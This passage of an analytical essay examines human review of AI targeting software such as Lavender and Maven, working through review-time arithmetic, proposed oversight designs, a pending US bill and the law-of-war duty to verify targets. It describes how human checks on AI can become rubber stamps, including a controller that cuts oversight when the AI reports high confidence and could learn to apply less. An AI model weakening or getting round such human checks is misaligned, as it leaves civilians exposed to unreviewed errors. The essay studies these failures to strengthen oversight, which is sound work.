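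The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software gave no alert. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence on Minab may have made this kind of error.

### Whether more time would help

Nobody seems to have published a military experiment that changes only the time available for a review. The West Point study had two time limits, but the shorter one came with more heavily obscured aircraft, so the effects of time and visibility cannot be separated. The main results also leave out the harder rounds. It is therefore unclear whether more time alone would help reviewers catch more errors.

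Longer checks may not always catch more errors. Cadets had at most 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, half the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each Lavender name, and they still resisted most bad advice. Their question was simple, and they could see the answer on the screen. The officers in the +972 account had to judge whether a man belonged to an armed group, which is much harder, and they reportedly did not look at the intelligence that might have told them. Doubling their time would have achieved little unless they also read that intelligence.

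In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so cadets could not have verified the advice by looking at the image for longer. A targeting officer with an outdated folder is in a similar position.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the most effective designs push people to engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Verification takes some time, so a very short limit rules it out. But a reviewer with plenty of time can spend it rereading the software's own summary. The length of a check is therefore a poor measure of its quality, unless the check was too short for the reviewer to have opened the evidence at all.

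### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. This was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The notice for that hearing lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The documents submitted for the record included Abraham's article on Lavender.

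Human Rights Watch gave reasons for this concern in June in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The paper argues that militaries are using AI at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. It adds that decision-support software can weaken human judgement, partly through automation bias and partly because people cannot see how the software reached its answer. The West Point results suggest that this weakening is real but limited, at least for trained people with the evidence in front of them.

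US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau had set out the opposing view that same month in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), published in Global Security Review. Fecteau says it is a misunderstanding to think that militaries approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the target and commanders make the final decision, so a quick final approval may be based on a lot of earlier work.

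Fecteau's argument is a good reply to anyone who judges the whole process by its last step. But Fecteau describes how the process is supposed to work and gives no review times or rejection rates. By Fecteau's account, people also validated the Minab strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews, and it went ahead. Fecteau ends with a warning similar to that of the witnesses, that reviewers may increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it.

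The value of several review stages depends on whether they can fail separately. If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, fewer than 3% get past all of them. But suppose half of the errors come from a false record that all three rely on, and none of them can detect those errors. If each reviewer still catches 70% of the rest, one reviewer would miss 65% of all errors and three would miss 51%.

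Reviewers at different stages also check different things. A lawyer reviewing a strike on a barracks considers whether forces are allowed to attack it and how many civilians might die, but usually accepts an analyst's judgment that it is a barracks.

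## Ways to arrange checks so that they cost less time

A lawyer and an analyst reviewing a strike on the same barracks answer different questions, so they can work at different times and spend different amounts of time on it. Most ideas for faster checking take advantage of this by doing some of the work earlier or reserving the long checks for strikes that can be delayed. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the seven designs below with real reviewers, so the time savings are calculated rather than measured.

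### Matching the check to the target

The simplest design is to give each nomination as much review as the target's expected time in place allows. In the earlier example, three people reviewed each of 1,000 daily nominations for an hour, which took 3,000 person-hours, or 375 reviewers. Suppose a duty officer first sorts the nominations into three groups.

| Group | Number | Check | Person-hours | Still there after this check | Still there after a one-hour check |
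|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buildings | 700 | 1 hour | 2,100 | 100% | 100% |
| Movable, average stay 4 hours | 250 | 10 minutes | 125 | 96% | 78% |
| Fleeting, average stay 30 minutes | 50 | 1 minute | 2.5 | 97% | 14% |

The review work drops to about 2,230 person-hours, which 278 reviewers can do. The force can strike about 48 of the 50 fleeting targets instead of 7, and 240 of the 250 movable ones instead of 195.

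Sorted checks also let more errors through. Suppose that 10% of the nominations in every group are wrong, that the evidence could expose 70% of these errors, and that a review team needs 10 minutes on average to spot one. The sorted checks would then lead to about 78 more strikes on real targets and about 12 more on wrong ones than checking every nomination for an hour. A commander might accept this if the 12 are likely to be decoys in a desert, but not if they are likely to be buses in a town. The length of the check should depend on the surroundings as well as on how long the target will stay.

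A one-minute check also has to start at once, because a launcher will probably have gone if its review waits an hour in a queue. A separate team for fleeting targets would have less than an hour of work a day, but it would need nine people to keep three on call around the clock. This would bring the total to about 287 reviewers, still below 375.

The sorting is the weak point, because staff who want a quick approval have a reason to call a building fleeting. If they did this with 200 of the 700 buildings, the force would need only about 205 reviewers, plus the people on call. This would look more efficient, but 200 buildings would have received a one-minute check for no good reason. A commander could guard against this by having somebody else review a sample of the "fleeting" targets afterwards.

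### Approving a class of targets in advance

A commander and a lawyer can decide once that forces may attack enemy tanks, instead of deciding again for each tank. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls this collective legal qualification. Militaries already do this when they declare an armed group hostile. Soldiers may then attack any member they have positively identified.

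In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, imagine a commander who lets an autonomous weapon attack armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets the area's boundaries, the features of a valid target, the confidence the software must reach and the conditions for aborting. Wesley and Poynton ask whether human judgement is any less meaningful here than when somebody clicks "approve" in the last second.

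If a lawyer spends 20 minutes on each of 300 tanks, the legal review takes 100 hours. Reviewing the tanks as a class before the battle might take one day. Advance approval also lets a unit act after losing contact with headquarters.

But approving the class does not settle whether the object under the camouflage net is a tank. Wesley and Poynton think software could be better than people at identifying it. They cite John Murray, a retired general, who recalled that a soldier who sorted 80% of vehicle flash cards correctly could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to soldiers, because 80% is a pass mark and many gunners presumably do better. With an error rate of 1.2%, software would still mislabel about 120 out of 10,000 civilian vehicles.

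A mistake in defining a class does more damage than a mistake about one target, because it repeats. If staff approve "trucks carrying long tubes" in order to hit rockets, every truck carrying drainpipes becomes a possible target. People can also leave a class without changing their appearance much, for example by surrendering, and somebody has to notice. Wesley and Poynton would keep the strictest human review for systems that select people or operate in populated areas, and allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment within set boundaries. That division seems sensible, although many targets, including the suspected weapons store on a shopping street, would still need the slower review.

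### Checking the features and thresholds before the software runs

Most arguments about human control concern the person who accepts or rejects a nomination. Wolf, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, argues that forces can also prevent errors much earlier. The table lists Wolf's stages, and the last column is a rough guide to when each check could happen.

| Stage | What people check | When |
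|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which kinds of people or objects forces may attack | Before the campaign |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort targets from civilians | Before the campaign |
| Choice of features | Which signs mark a target, and how many of them are enough | Before the software runs |
| Classification | Whether this person or object shows those signs | After the nomination |
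| Identification and location | Whether the person at this address is the one on the list | Just before the strike |

The choice of features matters most when software cannot directly detect what makes somebody a lawful target. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is usually a reliable sign of this. Members of an armed group may wear no uniform, so software must combine weaker signs, such as frequent changes of phone. Wolf uses the reported design of Lavender as an example, without assuming that the reports are accurate.

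Somebody must also decide how many signs are enough to nominate a person as a target. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show every sign are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every sign. Requiring fewer signs finds more of the real targets but also nominates more civilians.

Suppose there are 1,000 fighters. The strict threshold would produce about 505 names, 5 of them wrong. A looser one might find 800 of the fighters with 10% of its names wrong, which makes about 889 names, 89 of them wrong. Reviewers could then spend three person-hours on each name, catching 70% of the wrong names and mistakenly rejecting 5% of the fighters on the list.

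| | Names left on the list | Fighters | Wrong names | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, no review | 889 | 800 | 89 | none |
| Loose threshold, full review | 787 | 760 | 27 | about 2,670 person-hours |
| Strict threshold, no review | 505 | 500 | 5 | none |

The strict threshold removes more errors than the review does and causes no delay, but it gives up 300 fighters as targets, compared with 40 for the review. A force with more targets than weapons should probably prefer the threshold. A force that is short of targets will not want to use it, and Wolf accepts that such military disadvantages count when deciding which precautions are feasible.

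Nobody can choose a threshold well without knowing the error rate, so Wolf puts measuring it first. Analysts could estimate it by drawing 300 names at random from a list of 30,000 and spending three hours on each. That would take 900 hours, compared with 90,000 for the whole list. If 30 of the 300 names turned out to be wrong, the error rate for the full list would probably lie between about 7% and 13%.

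Knowing the error rate shows where further work would be worthwhile. Halving the errors in a list of 1,000 names removes 100 wrong names if 20% are wrong, but only 5 if 1% are.

Early checks cannot catch every error, because a measured error rate doesn't show which names are wrong and may not hold elsewhere. Wolf describes software trained in a place where the fighters mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and then make many more mistakes in a town where the civilians also belong to the fighters' ethnic group.

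Errors can also enter after a careful classification. Software like Lavender lists people but not their locations, so a second system has to find them later. That system may track the wrong person, for example if a listed person's phone now belongs to a cousin. Wolf points out that older procedures usually didn't need a separate step to find the person, since a soldier who sees an enemy uniform can already see where its wearer is. In the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building. Checking more carefully whether that other building was a lawful target could not have prevented this.

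### Reviewing while crews prepare the strike

In the sequence that Lowrance and colleagues describe, staff or software first choose a weapon, then check the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and an officer validates the target last, so every minute of validation adds to the delay. An analyst could instead start verifying what the object is as soon as the software nominates it, because whether it is a rocket launcher, for example, does not depend on which aircraft will attack it.

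If a review starts when the aircraft starts moving into position, the total delay is the longer of the two times instead of their sum. Suppose the review takes 20 minutes and the aircraft needs 30. Done one after the other, they take 50 minutes, and a launcher that stays in place for 30 minutes on average has a 19% chance of still being there. If both start together, they take 30 minutes and the chance is 37%, the same as with no check.

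Some checks have to wait. For example, staff cannot finish the estimate of civilian harm until they know which weapon the crew will use. Crews would also prepare some strikes that reviewers later reject. In the earlier example where reviewers reject 115 of 1,000 nominations, about one preparation in nine would be wasted.

A more serious problem is that a reviewer may find it harder to say no when an aircraft is already overhead. A firm rule that no crew may fire until the reviewer has approved the strike would help, because a late review would then delay the strike instead of counting as approval.

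AI could also reduce the benefit of this design. If planning tools choose aircraft in seconds, a review that runs alongside planning has less time before it becomes the slowest step. Flights still take as long as before, though, so reviews can run during them.

Several officers can also review different targets at once. Lowrance and colleagues want every level of command that shares an area to have authority to approve strikes, so that a busy headquarters can pass targets to a quieter one. This should shorten queues if the second headquarters knows the area as well as the first.

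### Letting software collect the evidence

Reviewers probably spend much of a long review looking for things, such as a recent photograph, a note in another database or the date on a report. Suppose they spend two and a half of the three person-hours for each target searching and the other half hour judging what they find. If software did all the searching, 1,000 nominations a day would require 63 reviewers instead of 375, and reviewers would still spend as long judging each target. The split between searching and judging is a guess.

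The kind of information the software collects matters more than how quickly it collects it. According to Wolf, a reviewer can catch an error by looking again at the data the software used and judging whether the result seems right, or by checking a feature the software has not used. When the software combines dozens of weak signs in a complicated way, a reviewer is unlikely to be able to retrace how it reached its result in the time available. Checking a new feature is more promising, provided that the feature helps distinguish correct targets from wrong ones. Reviewers reportedly checked whether Lavender's targets were male, which was a new feature, but nearly everyone wrongly named would also be male.

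The second program could repeat the first program's error. If it fills the folder with three reports copied from the database used for the nomination, they will look to the reviewer like strong agreement. It can also miss evidence in a system it cannot reach, such as the 2019 note about the Minab school, and the reviewer may be reassured when it finds no problem.

A safer tool would list the systems it could not search and show the age of each item. It would also search for evidence against the nomination and show the reviewer the newest image instead of a summary.

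### Setting a minimum review time

Approving a strike can take few actions. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A military could set the software to block the last click until a minimum time has passed.

A five-second check may give the enemy the initiative in missile defence, where a missile flying at one kilometre a second covers five kilometres in that time. Against launchers that stay in place for 30 minutes on average, the same delay would let about 3 in 1,000 leave before the strike. But a check this short would achieve very little, because a reviewer who needs 10 minutes on average to notice a problem has less than a 1% chance of noticing it in five seconds.

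A minimum of 10 minutes per target would do more. The targeting officer who thought he could sign off on 80 targets an hour would be able to approve at most 6, so the commander would have to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. The same minimum would mean losing 28% of the launchers, so it suits only fixed targets.

But a minimum review time does not ensure that the reviewer thinks about the decision. Wesley and Poynton describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm the software's choice. They warn that the click may become a ritual, and a 10-minute review can become one too. Reviewers would probably find more errors if they had to open the latest image and record its date than if they spent the same time watching a countdown.

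### A controller that varies human oversight

Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller, a small program that sets how many human checks each target needs and so decides which detections may skip re-inspection. Their paper appeared in a West Point repository, and their design is often more explicit than other versions of the idea.

The controller takes two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the AI's confidence in its detection, and the other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a volume knob. It then chooses one of three levels of oversight:

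- At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every step before the target moves on.
- At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the AI's confidence or the estimated danger to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict test.
- At the minimum level, software does everything up to the last step.

An officer makes the final decision to strike at all three levels.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. This avoids a sudden jump in oversight when confidence moves from, say, 79 to 80. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations of categories, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

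Each combination has a rule that prescribes minimum oversight (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). Suppose three of the four rules prescribe moderate oversight and the fourth, for moderate confidence with low tolerance, prescribes maximum. The result is:

0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.625

A value from 0.25 to 0.75 means moderate oversight, so a person will look at this target only if it fails one of the strict tests.

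If three early checks take 10 minutes each and the final decision takes 5, the controller could cut the total from 35 minutes under maximum oversight to 5 under minimum oversight. For launchers that stay in place for 30 minutes on average, the share still there after the final decision would rise from 31% to 85%.

The main weakness is that software can give a wrong identification a high confidence score. A model whose training data did not include a certain decoy may score it highly, and the controller would then remove the checks most likely to expose it. Confidence in a detection is also the wrong measure for many buildings, because software can detect a large building with a wall around it with high confidence and still be unable to tell whether it is a barracks or a school.

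Lowrance and colleagues rely on the final officer as a failsafe. But if software has done every earlier step, that officer is the first person to look at the target, and their five-minute decision is the only human review. Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version of the system could learn how much oversight to apply from how often people correct its decisions. If tired officers rarely correct anything, it would learn to apply less oversight.

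The paper proposes experiments but reports none. A fair first test would compare the controller's choices with the errors found in a slow, thorough review of the same targets. The proposal also includes a useful check that would not delay any strikes. Analysts would regularly search samples of raw images, without prompting from the software, for targets it had missed.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

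The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill, is less flexible than most of these designs. The sponsor's text would have the Pentagon name the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves AI. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would also have to verify any target with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

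The bill exempts missile defence, as well as systems designed to stop missiles, munitions or other weapons being used against the United States or its forces. It is unclear whether the second exemption would cover artillery firing back at a rocket launcher.

Wesley and Poynton worry that officials could turn the bill into a rigid requirement for real-time approval, which they think could lead to both American and civilian deaths. They acknowledge that the words "oversight, approval, or" allow a commander to authorise a class of targets beforehand. The verification clause looks stricter because it applies to "any target". A commander who approved a class of tanks in advance would apparently still need a second source for each tank.

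How much time this would take depends on what counts as a second source. If an analyst can open and examine an existing photograph in 10 minutes, checking the average of 340 targets a day in Iran would take about 57 hours of work, or seven analysts. This need not delay deliberate strikes. If a drone crew is already watching a launcher on video, the crew's own observation might count, and the check would take seconds. If the crew had to wait an hour for another aircraft, most launchers would be gone.

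The loose wording makes the less demanding readings more likely. "Not exclusively generated" is weaker than "free of AI", so a report that software drafted and an analyst edited might pass. The text also does not require the second source to be recent or independent of the first, so the outdated record behind the Minab strike could have satisfied it. The requirement would probably add little time for most targets, but it would also bring little benefit unless the Pentagon's procedures require more than the minimum.

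The bill went to the House Armed Services Committee on 16 July, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, and appears not to have moved since. Axios expected any limits on military AI to come through the annual defence policy bill instead. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the defence bill passed the House by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. In September the watchdog group POGO wrote that the Senate's version had not reached the floor and that the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add AI limits to the defence bill.

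Both versions already addressed the subject. The Senate draft would ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This is close to existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the policy calls for human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but does not require manual control of it.

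The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that supports target development and the choice of weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported in June. Such rules could cover the features and thresholds that Wolf wants people to check, long before anyone is waiting to fire.

The Human Authority bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress, within a year of the bill becoming law, how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. No such figure is public today. But Congress could receive a count of the strikes that checks prevented without learning how many would have hit the wrong target, because the bill does not require the Pentagon to report that.

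## What the law lets vary between a peer war and a counterinsurgency

The bills before Congress would add to an existing duty. The law of war requires armed forces to do everything feasible to verify a target before they attack it, in both peer wars and counterinsurgencies. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so this duty may require a three-hour review of one target and a quick look at another.

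### The duty to do everything feasible

The duty to verify targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. The duty therefore falls on planners as well as on the officer who gives final approval.

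The treaty had 174 parties in 2023, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the US military's legal manual from the West Point law blog Articles of War. The United States is not a party. The treaty deals mainly with wars between states, while a counterinsurgency is usually a war against an armed group. But custom, meaning general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, can also bind them. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably custom in both kinds of conflict.

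"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1996 agreement on landmines contains this definition, and Britain used the same wording when it ratified Additional Protocol I.

The US Defense Department now uses the same definition in its Law of War Manual. Just Security pointed out that the original 2015 edition never mentioned the duty to verify targets. A July 2023 update added a section on it, with examples of suitable checks, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law. The manual still uses the phrase "feasible precautions", where the treaty's supporters would say "all feasible precautions". Two members of Congress had complained that leaving out "all" dangerously lowers the standard.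 The department's chief lawyer explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives only the department's view, not necessarily that of the whole US government.

### Rules that stay the same

Forces may never deliberately attack civilians or civilian objects, however intense the war. As Wolf points out, a state cannot excuse such an attack by arguing that obeying the rule would have put it at too great a military disadvantage. Using software with an extremely high false-positive rate may also be an unlawful indiscriminate attack if reviewers do not correct the errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians to wars against armed groups as well.

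Proportionality is another fixed rule. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so the amount of harm it permits can differ between wars. Destroying a launcher that could close an airbase brings a larger advantage than killing one fighter with a rifle, and may therefore justify more harm to civilians nearby.

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status, and to presume that a house or school is not serving a military purpose if there is doubt about its use. Britain reads these rules as applying only when the doubt is substantial.

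Under the slightly different rule in the US manual, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected, and may attack only if the available information indicates a military objective. They may attack even if some doubt remains, provided that they honestly believe the target is lawful and have taken feasible precautions. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation. For example, being a man of military age is not enough to make somebody a target. By that standard, the reported check that a person on Lavender's list was male could not alone have justified a strike.

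The duty to resolve doubt is the same in every war, but the amount of remaining doubt a commander may accept can vary. Under the manual, whether a decision is reasonable depends partly on the time available, the danger to friendly forces, the expected advantage and the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong.

### Time, surveillance, staff and communications

The law lets the amount of checking vary with the means available. In a counterinsurgency, a drone can often circle over a suspected weapons store for hours because the insurgents cannot shoot it down. Against a peer's air defences, the same drone might survive for only a few minutes, leaving analysts with a satellite image from the day before. Jamming may cut a unit off from its lawyer, and a staff that used to have a week for each target may receive 1,000 nominations in a day.

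Wolf considers it a military disadvantage if a check delays an operation, uses up resources, endangers the attacker's own troops or makes the target harder to hit. The commentary in Articles of War agrees that troops under fire may have to respond at once, which limits what they can check.

However, time is not necessarily short in a peer war. US staff had months to prepare many of the opening strikes on Iran, while a patrol ambushed during a counterinsurgency may have seconds. A commander has to show why a particular check was impracticable for a particular target.

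### Policy that a government may loosen

Governments can choose to require checks that go beyond the law. One example is the near-certainty standard for avoiding civilian deaths that President Trump reportedly lifted in parts of Somalia in 2017. A government may relax such a policy without breaking the law of war, as long as the remaining checks meet the legal minimum.

Rules of engagement often contain policy of this kind. Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, gives historical examples in *Rules of Engagement in Large Scale Combat Operations* (Articles of War, 2024). During the Korean War, US orders banned air attacks on Chinese territory. In Vietnam, strikes on ports, railways and fuel depots needed approval from the head of Pacific Command or the president, until President Nixon removed many of the restrictions in 1972. The main purpose was to control escalation. Konchak expects similar limits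 in a war with Russia or China, because both have nuclear weapons.

Chris De Cock, formerly a senior military legal adviser at the EU, argues in *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Articles of War, 2024) that a large war needs only an authorisation to attack declared hostile forces. De Cock thinks rules requiring "minimum force" belong in peacetime operations, but accepts that attackers must still distinguish targets from civilians, take precautions and respect proportionality. Even this much looser approach would therefore keep the duty to verify targets.

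The US programme to reduce civilian harm was also mostly policy rather than law. Its 2022 action plan stated that nothing in it implied its measures were legally required. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the programme against the advice of senior officers, but it could be partly restored, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. In September, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

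These decisions did not change the duty to verify targets. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC lawyer, warned that if people discuss protecting civilians mainly as policy, they may forget that the law requires feasible precautions. He made the point in a 2024 debate that Voss, Thibodeau and colleagues published in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*. Charles Pede, a retired US Army lawyer who wants commanders to be less hesitant in a peer war, raised the opposite concern, that people would mistake the new policy for law.

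What the law requires can also change as militaries learn more. The US manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training, as an example of going beyond what the law requires. The 2023 commentary disagrees, arguing that training is a feasible precaution if a military knows that bias leads its staff to misidentify targets and that training would reduce the problem. By this reasoning, evidence that reviewers trust software too much could create a legal duty to address it.

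### Wolf's cost-benefit test

Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that an attacker must make a check if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it saves, outweighs the military disadvantage of making it. Just Security also describes feasibility as a balance. This test is separate from the proportionality rule, which weighs the civilian harm from a whole attack against its military advantage.

An analyst could spend 10 minutes looking at new images before a strike on either a fixed weapons depot or a rocket launcher that stays in place for 30 minutes on average. This check would stop half of the wrong strikes. The example assumes that 10% of nominations are wrong in a counterinsurgency fought in a town and 1% in a peer war fought in open country, and that each wrong strike kills four civilians. For simplicity, it also assumes that analysts never reject a real target. The table gives the results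 for 100 nominations.

| Target and war | Civilian deaths avoided | Real targets that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, counterinsurgency | 20 | 0 |
| Depot, peer war | 2 | 0 |
| Launcher, counterinsurgency | 20 | about 26 |
| Launcher, peer war | 2 | about 28 |

Checking all 100 depot nominations takes about 17 hours of staff time. Saving 20 lives clearly justifies that time, and saving two probably does too, so the law would require the check in both wars. A peer war might bring 1,000 depot nominations a day, but 21 analysts could check them all in one shift. The law might not require the check if those analysts were urgently needed to protect friendly troops, or if the enemy was about to empty the depots.

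Whether the check is required for launchers depends on what they do after they escape. Suppose the insurgents kill one soldier for every 10 launchers that escape. The check would lead to about 3 soldiers' deaths and save 20 civilians, so it would still be required on most views. If each escaped launcher in the peer war kills one soldier on average, the check would lead to about 28 soldiers' deaths and save 2 civilians, and Wolf's test would probably not require it.

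If the peer war's launchers were instead in a city, where 10% of nominations are wrong, the check would save 20 civilians and lead to about 26 soldiers' deaths. Wolf does not say how many soldiers' lives equal one civilian's, so reasonable commanders could disagree. If the launchers were firing at a town, the civilians killed there would also count against the check's delay. But if a drone could follow each launcher when it moved, hardly any would escape, and the law would require the check even in the peer war.

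The kind of war therefore matters only insofar as it affects these numbers. A peer war in a city may require more checking than a counterinsurgency in an empty desert.

One weakness of the test is that the attacker estimates both sides of the comparison and may exaggerate the military disadvantage of a check. A court could also read the definition of "feasible" more strictly than Wolf's test does, because looking at a launcher for 10 minutes is practically possible even if some launchers escape. Even when a check is not feasible, the strike is lawful only if the attacker has enough information to treat the target as military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

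### Time pressure that attackers create themselves

AI can nominate more targets than people have time to check. In a June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot use this as an excuse. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, but feasibility is "not infinitely elastic". If a military chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it remains responsible for the precautions it skips.

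Suppose software nominates 1,000 depots a day and the force has 100 reviewers, who can together complete about 267 three-hour reviews a day. The commander strikes all 1,000 and says there was no time to check the other 733. In Human Rights Watch's view, the commander could have struck fewer depots, used shorter checks or found more reviewers. The same argument could apply to a government that cuts its reviewing staff and then says it has too few people.

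The reply is that tempo is itself a military consideration. Hitting many targets quickly can stop an enemy from moving its weapons or organising a counterattack, and slowing down gives up that advantage. The US manual supports this reply, stating that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance, including in high-intensity conflict", if they assess the available information in good faith. The definition of "feasible" also refers to all the circumstances at the time and does not exclude those the attacker caused. A general who orders a fast advance also leaves less time for checks, but that does not make the advance unlawful.

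But the reply justifies speed only when the enemy could benefit from a delay. The commander has a weak case for skipping the checks if the 733 depots will still be full next week, and a much stronger one if the enemy will hand out the weapons tonight, even though the commander chose how many targets to attack. A daily quota of strikes would not be a good reason, because missing it does not help the enemy.

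The first day of the war in Iran shows why the timing of the check matters too. Surprise may have been a good reason to strike about 1,000 targets within 24 hours, but not to leave old intelligence unchecked during the months of planning, when the enemy was not yet reacting. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of using the software, including the choice of features and thresholds. Attackers can therefore be excused for a short final check when a launcher may leave in minutes, but not for failing to measure the software's error rate beforehand.

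Human Rights Watch cites academic work, rather than a decisive court ruling, for its argument about pressure that a military creates for itself. The argument is strongest against a military that could have avoided the pressure without giving up much.

### Whether AI makes more checking compulsory

AI can also reduce the effort a check takes, which makes the check harder to dismiss as impracticable. Another article in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways to gather and combine information. Wolf quotes an expert committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a UN war crimes tribunal. The committee concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly.

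Software could help with several of the checks that the US manual suggests. It could compare each target with the latest no-strike list, flag unreliable or outdated information, and prompt staff to review approved targets at reasonable intervals. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to compare old and new images of a building, checking 1,000 buildings would take about 167 hours. If software picked out the 50 that had changed, checking those would take a little over 8 hours. Under Wolf's test, this reduction in the military burden could make an optional check compulsory, provided that the software rarely missed a change.

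Better AI could also reduce how much human checking the law requires. If software cut the share of wrong nominations from 10% to 1%, a human check with the same catch rate would save a tenth as many civilians. A commander could then argue that a long review was no longer worth the time. But the commander would need an error rate measured in the current fighting, not on a test range or in an earlier war.

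The committee's reference to available means does not clearly oblige a military to buy such software, but it does matter for a military that already owns it. A force that can use AI to nominate 1,000 targets a day will struggle to argue that it was impracticable to check the dates on the intelligence behind them.

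## Whether looser checks would help win a peer war

The law leaves commanders some room to shorten checks in a peer war, but shorter checks would not necessarily help them win. Several US Army lawyers and generals think they would, because officers who learned to fight in Iraq and Afghanistan may hesitate when a few minutes could decide a battle. Researchers who have studied civilian harm for the Pentagon reply that many checks help forces hit the right target. The two groups often have different checks in mind, since the lawyers and generals mainly object to waiting for permission and the researchers mainly defend identifying the target.

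### The Eighteenth Gap

In 2017 a US Army study listed 17 gaps in the army's ability to fight a conventional war after years of counterinsurgency. In 2021 Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden added another in "The Eighteenth Gap": the gap between what the law of war requires and what soldiers and the public have come to expect after two decades of precise strikes under strict policies. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes the article as the most influential text in a wider movement among US military lawyers.

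Pede had made the argument in a 2020 speech, which appears in Duke University's *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT “hangover”*. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders worked from secure bases and could watch a target for hours before striking. Pede fears that an officer used to those conditions will see a column of tanks and stop to ask who may release the bomb and who must approve the expected civilian casualties.

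Pede illustrates the danger with a 2014 attack in the Donbas region of Ukraine. A drone hovered over two Ukrainian battalions for 30 seconds, and then Russian artillery opened fire. The Ukrainian commanders hesitated to fire back because they had orders not to provoke Russia. By Pede's account, the artillery destroyed both battalions within three minutes, killing 23 soldiers and wounding 93. The attack shows how fast a strong enemy can strike, but it is weak evidence against approval checks. The commanders were following orders to avoid escalation, not verifying a target, and return fire probably could not have saved their battalions in three minutes.

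A second example fits the argument better. In Articles of War's *Mind the Gap* (2024), Pede recalls talking to six senior infantry commanders after a large exercise in 2020. Mortars and artillery had fired on their troops from an enemy-fortified city, and the commanders had not fired back. They believed they had the authority to do so, but they "double-checked with higher headquarters." Checking took time and gave them no new information about the target.

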